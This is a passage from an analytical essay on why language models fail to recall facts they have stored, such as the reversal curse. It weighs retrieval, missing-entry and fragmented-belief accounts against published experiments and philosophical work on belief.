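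Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, each with and without thinking. They collected eight answers to every question and had another model grade them. A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It has encoded a fact if it passes at least one of the two tasks with the Wikipedia passage, without thinking. It knows a fact if it passes all four of the questions without the passage. The table gives the results for some of the models, as percentages of facts:

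| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 66.1 | 76.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The strongest models had encoded nearly all the facts but, without thinking, knew only about two-thirds of them. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, yet the share of facts that were encoded but still not known, even with thinking, rose from 13% in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model mainly adds to what it stores, and that recall is now the main limit on the best models.

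They also compared facts from the most-visited fifth of the pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it knew 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones without thinking. Many researchers had taken models' trouble with rare facts as a sign that the models hadn't memorized them.

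Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, and no more than 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The retrieval account predicts this difference, because extra text can help a model find a stored fact but can't supply one that it lacks.

### Why wording made no difference

On the retrieval account, a question that repeats the words in which a model learned a fact should be a better cue than a casual paraphrase. Calderon and colleagues compared models' success on the two wordings in 104 statistical tests, which covered every model, with and without thinking, on direct, reverse and multiple-choice questions. None of the differences was significant. Because they corrected strictly for running so many tests, a lone result would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to count. They could therefore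 have missed a small advantage, but a large one, like those that Jiang and colleagues found in BERT, would have shown up.

A model's overall success rate can stay the same when questions are reworded, even if individual answers change. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in each of two wordings, it may get the same 70 right both times, or as few as 40 of the same questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen 3, factual and mathematical questions in several wordings, with the randomness removed from the models' answers. Rewording typically changed overall accuracy by less than five percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions, a model was right on the original and usually wrong on the reworded versions, or the reverse.

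That 23% overstates how often models switched between right and wrong answers. Faghih and colleagues graded answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On one set of hard questions, the grade for GPT-3.5's answer changed for 21.8% of questions. But the model was correct on only 9.1% of them in the original wording and on 6.8% by majority across the rewordings, so at most about 16% of the questions can have changed to or from correct. The other changes were between a wrong answer and declining to answer.

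These flips give the retrieval account little support. Encoding specificity predicts that wording closer to the source will work better, not just that different wordings will give different results. If some facts come out only in Wikipedia's words and about as many come out only in conversational ones, then answers are unreliable, but similarity to the training text isn't what makes a cue good. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports large swings between five ways of putting a question in 31 models, with bigger swings in modern models than in GPT-2. However, its prompts contained a statement that contradicted what the model had learned, so the wording may have affected whether the model relied on the prompt or its memory, rather than whether it could recall the fact.

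### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Calderon and colleagues reason sensibly that one success in a suitable context is enough to show that a model has stored a fact, whereas a model that knows the fact should be able to state it however the question is put. But they require one success in two attempts for "encoded" and four in four for "known", so more facts will count as encoded than as known even if the Wikipedia passage is no better a cue than an ordinary question.

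Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, and that passing one makes it no more likely to pass another. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding task. The chance of failing both is 0.1 × 0.1, so 99% of facts count as encoded. The chance of passing all four questions is 0.9⁴, so only 66% count as known. A third of the facts therefore look like recall failures, although all six tasks were equally easy for the model.

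A small change to these assumptions nearly reproduces GPT-5's results. If it lacked 4% of the facts and passed each task about the others 90% of the time, it would have encoded 95% of the facts and would know 63%, compared with actual figures of 95.3% and 61.8%. These assumptions are too simple, since tasks about the same fact surely tend to succeed or fail together and reverse questions are harder than direct ones. But because they come so close to the actual results, the size of the gap alone is not evidence for the retrieval account. Elazar and colleagues found a similar gap in BERT without a Wikipedia passage, from 65.7% with at least one wording to 29.5% with all wordings.

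Calderon and colleagues could fairly reply that if a model has stored a fact and misses one question in ten about it, it has failed to retrieve the fact on that question. But this only shows that recall is unreliable. Their stronger claim is that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the conditions in which the model learned the fact, and to support it they need evidence that some cues are systematically better than others.

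The definitions also count some missing entries as recall failures. Both encoding tasks ask for the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text. A model that had a link from Love and Money to its bassist, Paterson, but none from Paterson to the band would pass both tasks and fail both reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure. In the larger models, 40% to 50% of the facts that were not known failed on the reverse questions alone. Calderon and colleagues rely on the multiple-choice results to argue that the reverse links exist.

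The popularity pattern is harder to explain by the definitions. If every task had the same 90% chance of success, popular facts would do no better than rare ones. If the chance were instead 96% per task for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, the definitions would give recall rates of 85% and 63%, almost exactly what Calderon and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro, with about 99% or more of both groups encoded. So the definitions may partly explain why the encoding gap is small and the recall gap is large, but they can't explain why models are less reliable on rare facts. Rare facts may have weaker entries that more common facts easily outweigh, as the ratio rule suggests.

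Recovery by thinking is stronger evidence. Thinking recovered facts that had failed both encoding tasks far less often than it recovered the others. If every fact had the same chance of success on every task, the two rates should have been about equal. Bad luck also can't explain why a model usually fails the same question in most of eight attempts, and thinking shouldn't help if the question itself were faulty. The results suggest that facts that pass an encoding task differ in some real way from those that don't, and that models can often retrieve the former by thinking.

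### Whether the passage is a cue or a clue

Encoded facts might still not differ from other facts in whether the model has stored them. A hundred words of context may help the model retrieve a stored answer, or help it work out one it has not stored. The same problem arises with Tulving and Pearlstone's category names, which could have helped people either recall a word or guess it.

Calderon and colleagues tried to remove facts that a model could guess. Their instructions to Gemini included the example of an airline based in Johannesburg, where anyone can fill in "South Africa" without knowing the airline. After several rounds of checking, they kept about a third of the candidates. But some of the examples labeled excellent in the instructions look guessable too. In one, the model has to name the fungus that causes Panama disease, *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*, after the text has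 mentioned that the disease is also called Fusarium wilt. In another, it has to give Liam Broady's profession after the words "is a British professional", and "tennis player" would be a good guess even for someone who had never heard of him. Calderon and colleagues left the documents that supplied these examples out of the final set, but Gemini applied the same standard to the rest.

The risk of guessing depends on the kind of answer. Nobody could guess the name Bobby Paterson from knowing that a Glasgow band needed a bassist. The smallest Gemma model read the same passages as the others but had encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so the passages don't simply give the answers away. Still, larger models are better at both guessing and remembering, and the rise from 14.3% to 98.1% could reflect both.

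As a control, researchers could write passages in the same style about events after a model's training ended, have the model complete them, and measure how often it was right. Any correct completions would come from guessing or inference, so researchers could subtract that rate from the encoding score. Until someone does this, 95% to 98% is best read as an upper estimate of how many of these facts the strongest models had stored in a form they could retrieve with help.

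## The view that belief is divided between contexts

On the retrieval account, a model that misses a question has one stock of information and has failed to reach the right item in it. The divided-belief account grew out of a different kind of case, in which a person answers readily every time but the answers are inconsistent. The philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example in 1982. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway near it ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. Yet he never believed all three combined. He explained this by saying that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments. One contained the belief about the street, another the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel.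 He drew on different fragments in different situations, so he never used all his beliefs at once. When he finally put them together, he decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a person would behave. If you ask him for north on Nassau Street, he points across the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the track. To get from one to the other, he sets off at right angles to the one he is on. Egan objects to explaining this by crediting him with one inconsistent picture of Princeton, because it is unclear how anyone would act on such a picture. In each setting, Lewis behaves like someone with an ordinary map that disagrees with the map he uses elsewhere. Egan borrows an image from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, in which a person's beliefs are an atlas and the situation determines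 which page they use.

Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, the other founder of the view, also had a technical reason for wanting several maps. They represented a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. A person believes a claim if it is true in every world in the set. Let E be the worlds where Nassau Street runs east to west, N those where the railway runs north to south, and P those where they are parallel. Someone who held all three beliefs in one state would be left with the worlds that E, N and P have in common:

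E ∩ N ∩ P = ∅

No world fits all three, so the set is empty. Every claim is trivially true throughout an empty set, so this person would believe everything, including that Princeton is on the moon. Two sets avoid the problem:

B₁ = E ∩ P and B₂ = N ∩ P

Both sets contain some worlds. P is true in every world in both sets, which is why Lewis always treated the street and the railway as parallel, but E is true in every world only in the first.

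Stalnaker also used fragments to explain why people miss the consequences of what they believe. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, illustrate this with a football match. Suppose a person believes that it is raining and that rain means AC Milan's game is off. If one set of possible worlds represents everything the person believes, the game is off in every world in that set, so the person could never miss this conclusion. But a person who has the two beliefs in separate fragments can miss it until something brings them together.

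Place and time alone don't determine which fragment guides a person's behavior. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's about Ron, who plays expert chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Ron does both at once, so which fragment guides him must depend on whether he is moving a piece or talking.

### Access tables

A list of someone's fragments doesn't specify when each one guides them. Egan points out that a person who used Lewis's street map on the train and his railway map on the street would have the same two fragments as Lewis but behave quite differently. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, solve this with an access table, which pairs each body of information with the condition under which a person can use it.

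They begin with the reverse phone book, which is sorted by number instead of by name. Hackers in the early 1980s prized these books because they could look up who was at a number, call it, and use the name to win that person's confidence. A reverse phone book contained the same listings as the ordinary one, but a hacker with only the ordinary one would have had to search hundreds of pages for a single number.

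Human memory can work like this too. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, who has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden whom he seldom sees. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If you ask him who lives in 23-H, he groans, mutters that he knows this, and can't answer. His access table has these two rows, among others:

| Condition | Information Jack can use |
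|---|---|
| Given a name and asked for the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Given an apartment and asked for the name | Nothing relevant |

Jack could correctly deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he couldn't greet her by name through her door.

Elga and Rayo argue that we can't describe Jack without mentioning conditions. If he simply believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail both. Saying that Jack has no such belief until a question produces it doesn't avoid the problem, because something about him beforehand must explain why one question produces it so easily and the other doesn't. If this is a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it, we still have to specify which questions make him recall it, so we still need the table.

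Another of their examples is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people struggle with it, although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them the answer in advance, they might have thought they already knew it. Elga and Rayo think that solving the puzzle makes information people already had accessible for a new purpose, without teaching them anything new. They acknowledge that some philosophers think the solver does learn something.

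In these two cases, the information is accessible in one condition but not the other. In another of their examples, a witness to a crime has an answer in both conditions. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces out of line-ups, but when she works with a police artist, she just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face.

| Condition | Information the witness can use |
|---|---|
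| Picking the criminal out of a line-up | He had a thin, bearded face |
| Helping an artist to sketch him | He had a fat face and no beard |

She doesn't hesitate, so it would be wrong to call her uncertain. We might call her confused, or say she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't. But either description would fit equally well a second witness who picked beardless men out of line-ups and sketched bearded ones, so only the table distinguishes the two witnesses.

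The conditions in a table can also differ in how a person has to answer. Competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but if you ask them to explain how to turn right, most will say to steer right.

An access table doesn't determine whether a person believes something overall. Stalnaker relied on the principle that a person believes a claim if any one of their belief states includes it. Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for access tables and suggest ascribing a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it. Under Stalnaker's principle, GPT-4's answer to the direct question would be enough for it to count as believing that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, whereas Elga and Rayo's answer would depend on how much of its other behaviour the information guides.

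### Jack and the reverse question

GPT-4's access table for Cruise's mother looks just like Jack's:

| Condition | Information GPT-4 can use |
|---|---|
| Given Cruise and asked for his mother | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is his mother |
| Given Pfeiffer and asked for her son | Nothing relevant |

A theory that philosophers devised for human minds already covers both the reversal curse and ordinary retrieval failure. One of Egan's main examples is Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. A psychologist would say that the second question was a better retrieval cue. Egan presents the case as a reason to adopt fragmented models of belief, because no single belief state explains both responses. Lewis thought that his beliefs failed to appear all at once because of either how he stored them or how he used them,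 but he didn't say which.

This breadth makes the theory hard to test against the others. Elga and Rayo say that a person can have access to information without having represented it in advance. They borrow a comparison from Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop has it in the warehouse or prints it on demand. An access table likewise doesn't show why a row is blank. GPT-4's second row would be blank whether its weights contained a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise that the question didn't trigger or contained no such link. The largest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues trained on invented people had the same pattern, although its training text gave those facts in only one order.

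The phone book is, if anything, closer to the missing-entry account than to the retrieval account. An ordinary phone book contains the name for each number in the sense that a patient reader could find it, just as someone who inspected the toy table linking Cruise to his mother could find her son. But the book has no entries listed by number. "The same information, arranged for a different purpose" is therefore a fair description of a model that lacks the reverse entry.

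The divided-belief account competes with the other two only if it adds something to an access table, namely that one body of belief guides the model when the direct question succeeds and a different one guides it when the reverse question fails. Jack's groaning gives no reason to think this of him, since nothing seems to be guiding his answer. The witness gives a much better reason, because each of her rows contains a definite picture of the man.

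### Fragments as separate stores

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, do make a stronger claim. They argue that the human mind stores beliefs in separate structures, and they contrast this with the familiar image of a single web of belief. Their two theories differ on five points:

| | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One database | Several, which the mind can access independently |
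| Revising beliefs | Takes all of a person's beliefs into account | Normally happens in one fragment at a time |
| Contradictions | Disappear when any belief changes | Disappear within a fragment but can survive between fragments |
| Copies | One of each belief | The same belief can be in several fragments |
| Beliefs hardest to give up | Those whose loss would force the most other changes | Those with the most copies |

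The last row explains one of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's more surprising claims, that people will more readily accept, on the word of experts, that two and two don't always make four than that they themselves are bad or stupid. If beliefs form a web, people should find logic and arithmetic hardest to give up, since so much depends on them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the belief that one is a good person has copies in a great many fragments.

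If the mind stores beliefs this way, changing an irrelevant detail of the setting should change which beliefs a person uses. Bendaña and Mandelbaum point to cases like the rat that feared a tone again when it went back to its first chamber, and add that such responses can return after as many as 160 trials meant to extinguish them. They also cite Vul and Pashler (2008), who asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the two guesses drew on different fragments with different errors.

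The guessing experiment is weaker evidence than they suggest. Suppose a person has a single store of information but consults it imperfectly, so each guess is their best estimate plus a random error. If the errors in two guesses are independent and each has variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/2. Averaging two guesses would then help even without fragments, and a delay would help further by letting people forget their first guess. The result is evidence only against the view that people have a single web of belief and consult all of it every time.

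Bendaña and Mandelbaum also cite an experiment by Hupbach and colleagues (2008), which bears more directly on storage because it concerned where new information goes. People memorized a list of twenty everyday objects and later learned a second list. Some returned to the first room and recalled the earlier task before learning the second list. They later listed many objects from the second list as if they had been on the first, but didn't make the opposite mistake. Others learned the second list in a new room with a new experimenter and no reminder. They made fewer mistakes, equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's explanation is that the reminder reopened the first list's fragment and the new objects went into it. But in the version they describe, the reminder, the room and the experimenter all changed together, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

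Bendaña and Mandelbaum also propose, more speculatively, how the mind chooses a fragment. Each fragment has a heading, usually a place, and the mind searches the headings before the contents. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. The word goes into your Bar Bert fragment, and you will recall it faster after someone mentions the café. If a friend then tells you something about Bar Bert while you are in Cafe Cat, that fact goes into your Cafe Cat fragment, and a later mention of Bar Bert is unlikely to bring it to mind. When no heading fits, the mind tries a fragment headed by something else in the scene, then a recently used one, then the largest.

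Egan thinks this proposal may not account for Ron, who uses two fragments in the same room at the same moment. But it has the clear merit of being testable, because it specifies in advance which fragment a setting will activate.

### Two readings of the same experiments

Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite Thomson and Tulving's 1970 experiments as support for their headings. If people store information under the setting where they learned it, they should recall it better in that setting. But Thomson and Tulving varied the word beside each target, not the setting. Their results would support headings if a neighbouring word can be one, but such a heading would be very different from Bar Bert. Experiments that do vary the place typically find only a small effect. We would expect a larger one if the mind began every search with a fragment headed by the current place. The rules for what to try next soften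 this prediction, but they also make it harder to refute.

Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, argues that the same kind of memory research counts against fragments. You may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until someone shows you "Sal_". A cue can help you recall one memory but not another in the same memory system. Norby's example is someone who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may bring the first two beliefs to mind but not the third, so this person could go on contradicting themselves as Lewis did. Yet psychologists have evidence that people store facts about animals together, in a separate system from facts about tools. A boundary between fragments would have to divide the animal system, and would correspond to nothing psychologists have found.

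Norby allows that fragments might still be a useful way of modelling beliefs even if nothing in the mind corresponds to them. The model would then need a law connecting beliefs to behaviour, such as:

If you believe that p, then when the fragment containing that belief is active, you will act as if p is true.

Norby asks what it means for a fragment to be active. The only available answer seems to be that you are disposed to act as if its beliefs were true. But then the law becomes the claim that when you are disposed to act as if p is true, you are disposed to act as if p is true. To get real predictions, we would have to specify what activates a belief, such as how recently you recalled it and what cues are present. Those conditions would then explain the behavior without any need for fragments.

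A weaker law, that you will act as if p is true in some circumstances, is too easy to satisfy. Norby adapts an example from Stalnaker in which someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole their hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with it to keep the conversation moving. You act as if the tooth is gold in that conversation, so the weaker law doesn't distinguish belief from polite pretence.

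The objection applies to the reverse question. We can't explain the model's answer by saying that a question beginning with Pfeiffer's name activates a fragment that doesn't include her son, unless we can tell in advance which questions will activate that fragment.

Elga and Rayo accept the first half of Norby's argument, since they never meant the rows of an access table to match components of the mind. They compare themselves to decision theorists, who assign a person a degree of belief of one third without supposing that the number is written anywhere in the brain. As for triviality, they agree, citing Norby, that a table with too many specific conditions would merely list what someone does. The conditions in a good table must be narrow enough to predict as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but still broad enough to describe that behaviour systematically.

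GPT-4's answers about celebrities illustrate this trade-off. A two-row table could record that the model has the relevant fact when given the celebrity and nothing when given the parent. This table is simple and would predict the model's answers about celebrities we haven't asked about yet. But GPT-4 correctly answered 33% of the reverse questions about 1,573 pairs, so the second row would be wrong about roughly 520 of them. We could add a row for parents who are famous themselves, which would presumably fix some of the errors, and keep adding rows until every pair had its own. The table would then make no errors, but it would explain nothing. The two-row table does explain something, because it identifies the direction of the question as what matters. But that direction is a fact about the cue, and the retrieval and missing-entry accounts can both use it without mentioning belief.

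Egan regards the danger of triviality as an urgent open problem. He describes two ways to avoid it. One is to constrain the fragments by how we interpret people in general, as Elga and Rayo do. The other is to require that the fragments match how the mind really stores information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take the second way, so they need to explain how to tell a divided store from a single store that people search badly. They raise this question in a footnote. Because they classify databases partly by the patterns of access they allow, they see no important difference between having two databases but reaching only one at a time and having one database but reaching only half of it. They write of the question of what evidence could tell poor search from poor organization that "we have absolutely no idea of how to go about addressing it".

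On those terms, the retrieval account and the divided-belief account differ in name only. Bendaña's later dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), makes the overlap part of the definition. It defines the minimal version of the view as the claim that human access to information is selective and depends on conditions, rather than always on and complete. Tulving and Pearlstone's finding that students recalled more words when given category names would be enough to establish that claim. The definition is reasonable for a philosopher whose opponents model people as using everything they believe at once, but it can't help anyone decide why a language model failed to name Pfeiffer's son.

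### When one fragment contains too much

Other critics accept that people have limited access to their information but deny that fragments explain it. They object that the view still implies that people reason far better within each fragment than they really do.

Bjerring and Tang present this as a proof. Suppose that in one fragment a person knows the axioms of a logical system and its rules of inference. The fragment is a set of possible worlds, so the axioms are true in all of them. The first line that follows from the axioms by one of the rules must also be true in all of them, and so must each later line, to the end of the longest proof. The person therefore knows every theorem in that fragment, which no human does. A defender could spread the axioms across different fragments. But another critic, Soysal, points out that people don't stop knowing the axioms while they prove a theorem,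 any more than chess players forget the rules during a game.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* applies this objection to Lewis. If one of his fragments contains the beliefs that Nassau Street runs east to west and that the railway is parallel to it, it must also contain the belief that the railway does not run north to south. There should then be some situation in which Lewis acts on that belief. But he may never have drawn that conclusion. Perhaps he would always have said that the railway ran north to south, and walked north or south to see more of it. The paper concedes that nobody knows how Lewis would have behaved, and argues only that someone in his position could behave like this. Egan instead gives Lewis one map on which the street and the railway both run east to west and another on which both run north to south. Fragments fit Egan's version of Lewis well, but not the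 paper's.

The paper's alternative is that people lack access to information because of how their minds process it. It illustrates this with a simple machine of Stalnaker's, which receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states settle whether the sum is even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum. Suppose the machine also has a third component, which gives one signal when the first two agree and another when they disagree. The sum is even exactly when both numbers are even or both are odd, so the machine can now report whether it is even.

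The new machine also has a gap, because it gives the same signal for two even numbers as for two odd ones. It can't report whether the first number is even, although one of its parts still registers whether it is. This is a limit of the machine's design rather than a case of divided belief, because a fragment has to guide behaviour in at least some situations, and no situation makes this machine's output depend on whether the first number is even. Stalnaker accepted that some cases are like this, and the paper argues that they all are.

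In his blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz uses a chess example to reach a similar view. He imagines making a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knew every fact that someone could use to explain the mistake to him, such as where the bishop could go. Fragmentation would explain this if his knowledge of the bishop were in one fragment and his knowledge of the other pieces in another. But people can typically combine two or three such facts and fail with seven or eight, and no fragment model Schwarz knows of accounts for that. He calls fragmentation a "crude simplification". He thinks the real difficulty is retrieving information in the form a task needs from a store that contains many forms and may be badly indexed.

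On Stalnaker's theory, divided belief can explain the reversal curse only if the model switches fragments between the direct question and the reverse one. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" are true in exactly the same possible worlds, if we take it for granted that Cruise is a man, so any fragment that includes one includes the other. Stalnaker also allowed for explanations that don't involve fragments. Someone may not realize that two sentences express the same claim, or may lack the computing power to use information they have. The first explanation is unlikely to apply to GPT-4, which can reverse the fact when it appears in the prompt. The second is based on processing, and it allows that the model may have a single store but be unable to get a fact out of it in reversed form. The retrieval and missing-entry accounts are both versions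 of this second explanation.

This argument does not apply to Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, because their fragments contain mental representations rather than sets of worlds. A single fragment could contain a representation of the fact in one direction but not the other. The reversal curse would then give no evidence of a boundary between two fragments.

### Fragments in language models

Philosophers developed these ideas for people, but Elga and Rayo designed access tables to apply across different kinds of mind. They imagine a bar of aliens with very different brains and suggest that two of them could still have the same information under the same condition. That is enough to justify making a table for a language model. It also matters little whether the model's states count as beliefs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models have internal states that represent the world,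 but raises the worry that none of them are beliefs, because a false belief is defective, while a representation can be false without being defective. Bendaña and Mandelbaum tell readers with this kind of worry to replace "belief" with "information" throughout, which leaves their five theses intact.

A likely source of division in a model is the text it learned from. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, who belongs to one of three types that disagree with one another. The paper tested the idea by training a small network on 10,000 documents, each ten symbols long. The network's own documents contradicted one another, so no coherent set of beliefs fitted its output as a whole. But each training document came from one author, and some of the authors were consistent, so a network that imitates such documents well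 will tend to be consistent within each document while expressing different beliefs in different ones. The paper acknowledges that this toy text is very unlike real language, but notes that most web text is also written by individuals, each with their own aims and state of mind.

We could describe such a network with an access table that has one row for each type of author, where the opening of a document determines the row. This is a better candidate for divided belief than the Pfeiffer question, since the rows would contain conflicting claims, as the witness's do. It also avoids Norby's charge of triviality, because the types of author exist independently of the network's answers. An experimenter who knows which type of author wrote the opening can therefore predict what the network will assert later in the document.

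Most tests of what models believe examine only one row of the access table. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. On a set of questions called Leap-of-Thought, the paper found that models could give answers that were more or less accurate and logically coherent. It warns that this consistency may not carry over to other contexts or ways of measuring belief. The definition also has trouble with the example of Cruise's mother. The forward and reverse questions both seem to ask about the fact directly, and GPT-4 answers only one of them, so by this definition it has no belief on the matter. An access table would at least record the question it answers correctly.

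Howe and Wingate found that models can build parallel versions of the same content in different languages. This matches another of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theses, that separate fragments may have their own copies of a belief. If the match is real, training that corrects a claim in English should sometimes leave a Swahili copy unchanged.

People and language models differ in how such divisions end. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that when two conflicting fragments become active together, the mind merges them and deletes the weaker belief or moves it elsewhere. Something like this happened to Lewis, whose beliefs about Princeton changed permanently once he put them together. A language model may also detect a conflict when both claims appear in its prompt, and may settle on one of them for the rest of the conversation. But conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so any division in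 them will remain until a developer trains the model again.

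## What success with a better cue proves

If GPT-4 can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son when given a hint, a list of options or time to think, that doesn't prove it stored the fact from mother to son, the direction in which the question asks for it. The same help can also let a model answer correctly when it stored the fact only from son to mother.

### Reverse questions about real facts

The best evidence that the reversal curse is a failure of recall comes from WikiProfile, a question set that Calderon and colleagues built from Wikipedia. They looked at facts that a model had encoded, and counted a fact as recalled in one direction if the model answered both wordings of the question correctly. With thinking off, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones.

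The gap between direct and reverse questions disappeared in multiple choice. A model asked which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed, for example, had to choose from Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Thinking nearly closed the gap without answer options. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the link in both directions should struggle with reverse questions in any format. They conclude that the models have the link but fail to recall it.

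They also checked whether their method had favoured direct questions, since the tasks used to decide whether a fact is encoded ask for the same item as the direct question. The pattern held when they included every fact, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

A reverse question sometimes needs extra detail to have a single answer. Many films might have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. A model could identify the film from her name without linking it to the festival. GPT-5's 74% may therefore overstate how often it can recall the first item in a fact from the second.

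### Options as forward cues

A list of options gives the model the answer it couldn't produce. Suppose a model has a link from Oasis to the Boardwalk club but none from the club to the band. Asked which band played its first gig there, it fails. If the question lists Oasis, Blur, Pulp and Suede, the model can recall where each band first played and pick the one that fits. Similarly, finding the owner of a number in an ordinary phone book means searching the whole book, but someone given four possible names can just look up each one.

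Some made-up probabilities show how well this can work. Suppose that the model, given Oasis, assigns a probability of 0.60 to the Boardwalk, and given any of the other three bands, 0.02. If all four bands are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(Oasis | Boardwalk) = 0.60 / (0.60 + 3 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Every number on the right side of the equation is for going from a band to a club. The model picks the correct band 91% of the time without any link from club to band, the direction the question requires. Without the list of bands, the sum would have to cover every band the model has encountered.

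The same reasoning explains why the gap disappears. A model that has the forward link for 82.9% of the facts, has no reverse links, and guesses among four options when the forward link is missing would score 0.829 + 0.171/4, or about 87%, on both direct and reverse multiple choice. It could do better on reverse questions. If it lacks the link for the right band but has stored where two of the others first played, it can rule those two out and guess between the remaining two. It can't do this on a direct question, which names only one band. One-way storage therefore predicts what Calderon and colleagues found, including the advantage for reverse questions in nine models.

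Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, showed this happening in models whose training they controlled. They fine-tuned six chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. Some facts put the name first and others the description, and no fact appeared in both orders. They then asked open questions, scored by how many words of the right answer appeared in the reply, and questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The table gives the range across the six models, in percent:

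| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 91.5–97.4 | 65.3–74.7 |
| Name first | Description | 0.3–3.9 | 64.8–78.3 |
| Description first | Name | 4.9–11.1 | 24.2–28.2 |
| Description first | Description | 84.6–94.2 | 22.3–31.4 |

In the second row, models that had only read the name first could almost never produce it from the description, yet they usually picked it from a list. Four of the models also had to write down the most relevant fact they knew before choosing. Even when the question gave a description, 82% to 97% of the facts they wrote about these celebrities began with a name. They had taken the names from the options and gone from name to description, the order in which they had read the facts.

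The last row is stranger because these models could name the person from the description, but were reduced to guessing when a multiple-choice question added four names to it. One had read that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is called Uriah Hawthorne. Given four names, including his, it answered that Xavier Pendleton had composed the piece. It seems to have started from the names, which didn't help, and ignored the description that would have worked. Similarly, people failed to recognize "water" as a word they had studied but recalled it when given "whisky". The models' result is good evidence for the retrieval account's general claim that a model can have a fact and miss it because of how a question is put. It also means that neither passing nor failing a multiple-choice question shows whether an entry is there.

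Lin and colleagues conclude from the success in the second row that models understand that "A is B" implies "B is A", and they call the reversal curse a deficiency in backward recall. The models did use the equivalence when both items were in the prompt, but this shows only that they can reason over a prompt, and even weak models can reverse a fact they have just read. Nobody has shown that GPT-5 handles options the way these smaller models do, but until someone rules that out, its multiple-choice scores are not evidence that it has reverse links.

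### Answers that a model never gives but can recognize

Researchers can also look for a fact inside the network. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 questions concerning spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers. They then measured knowledge by pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one and counting how often a scoring method put the correct one higher:

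K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

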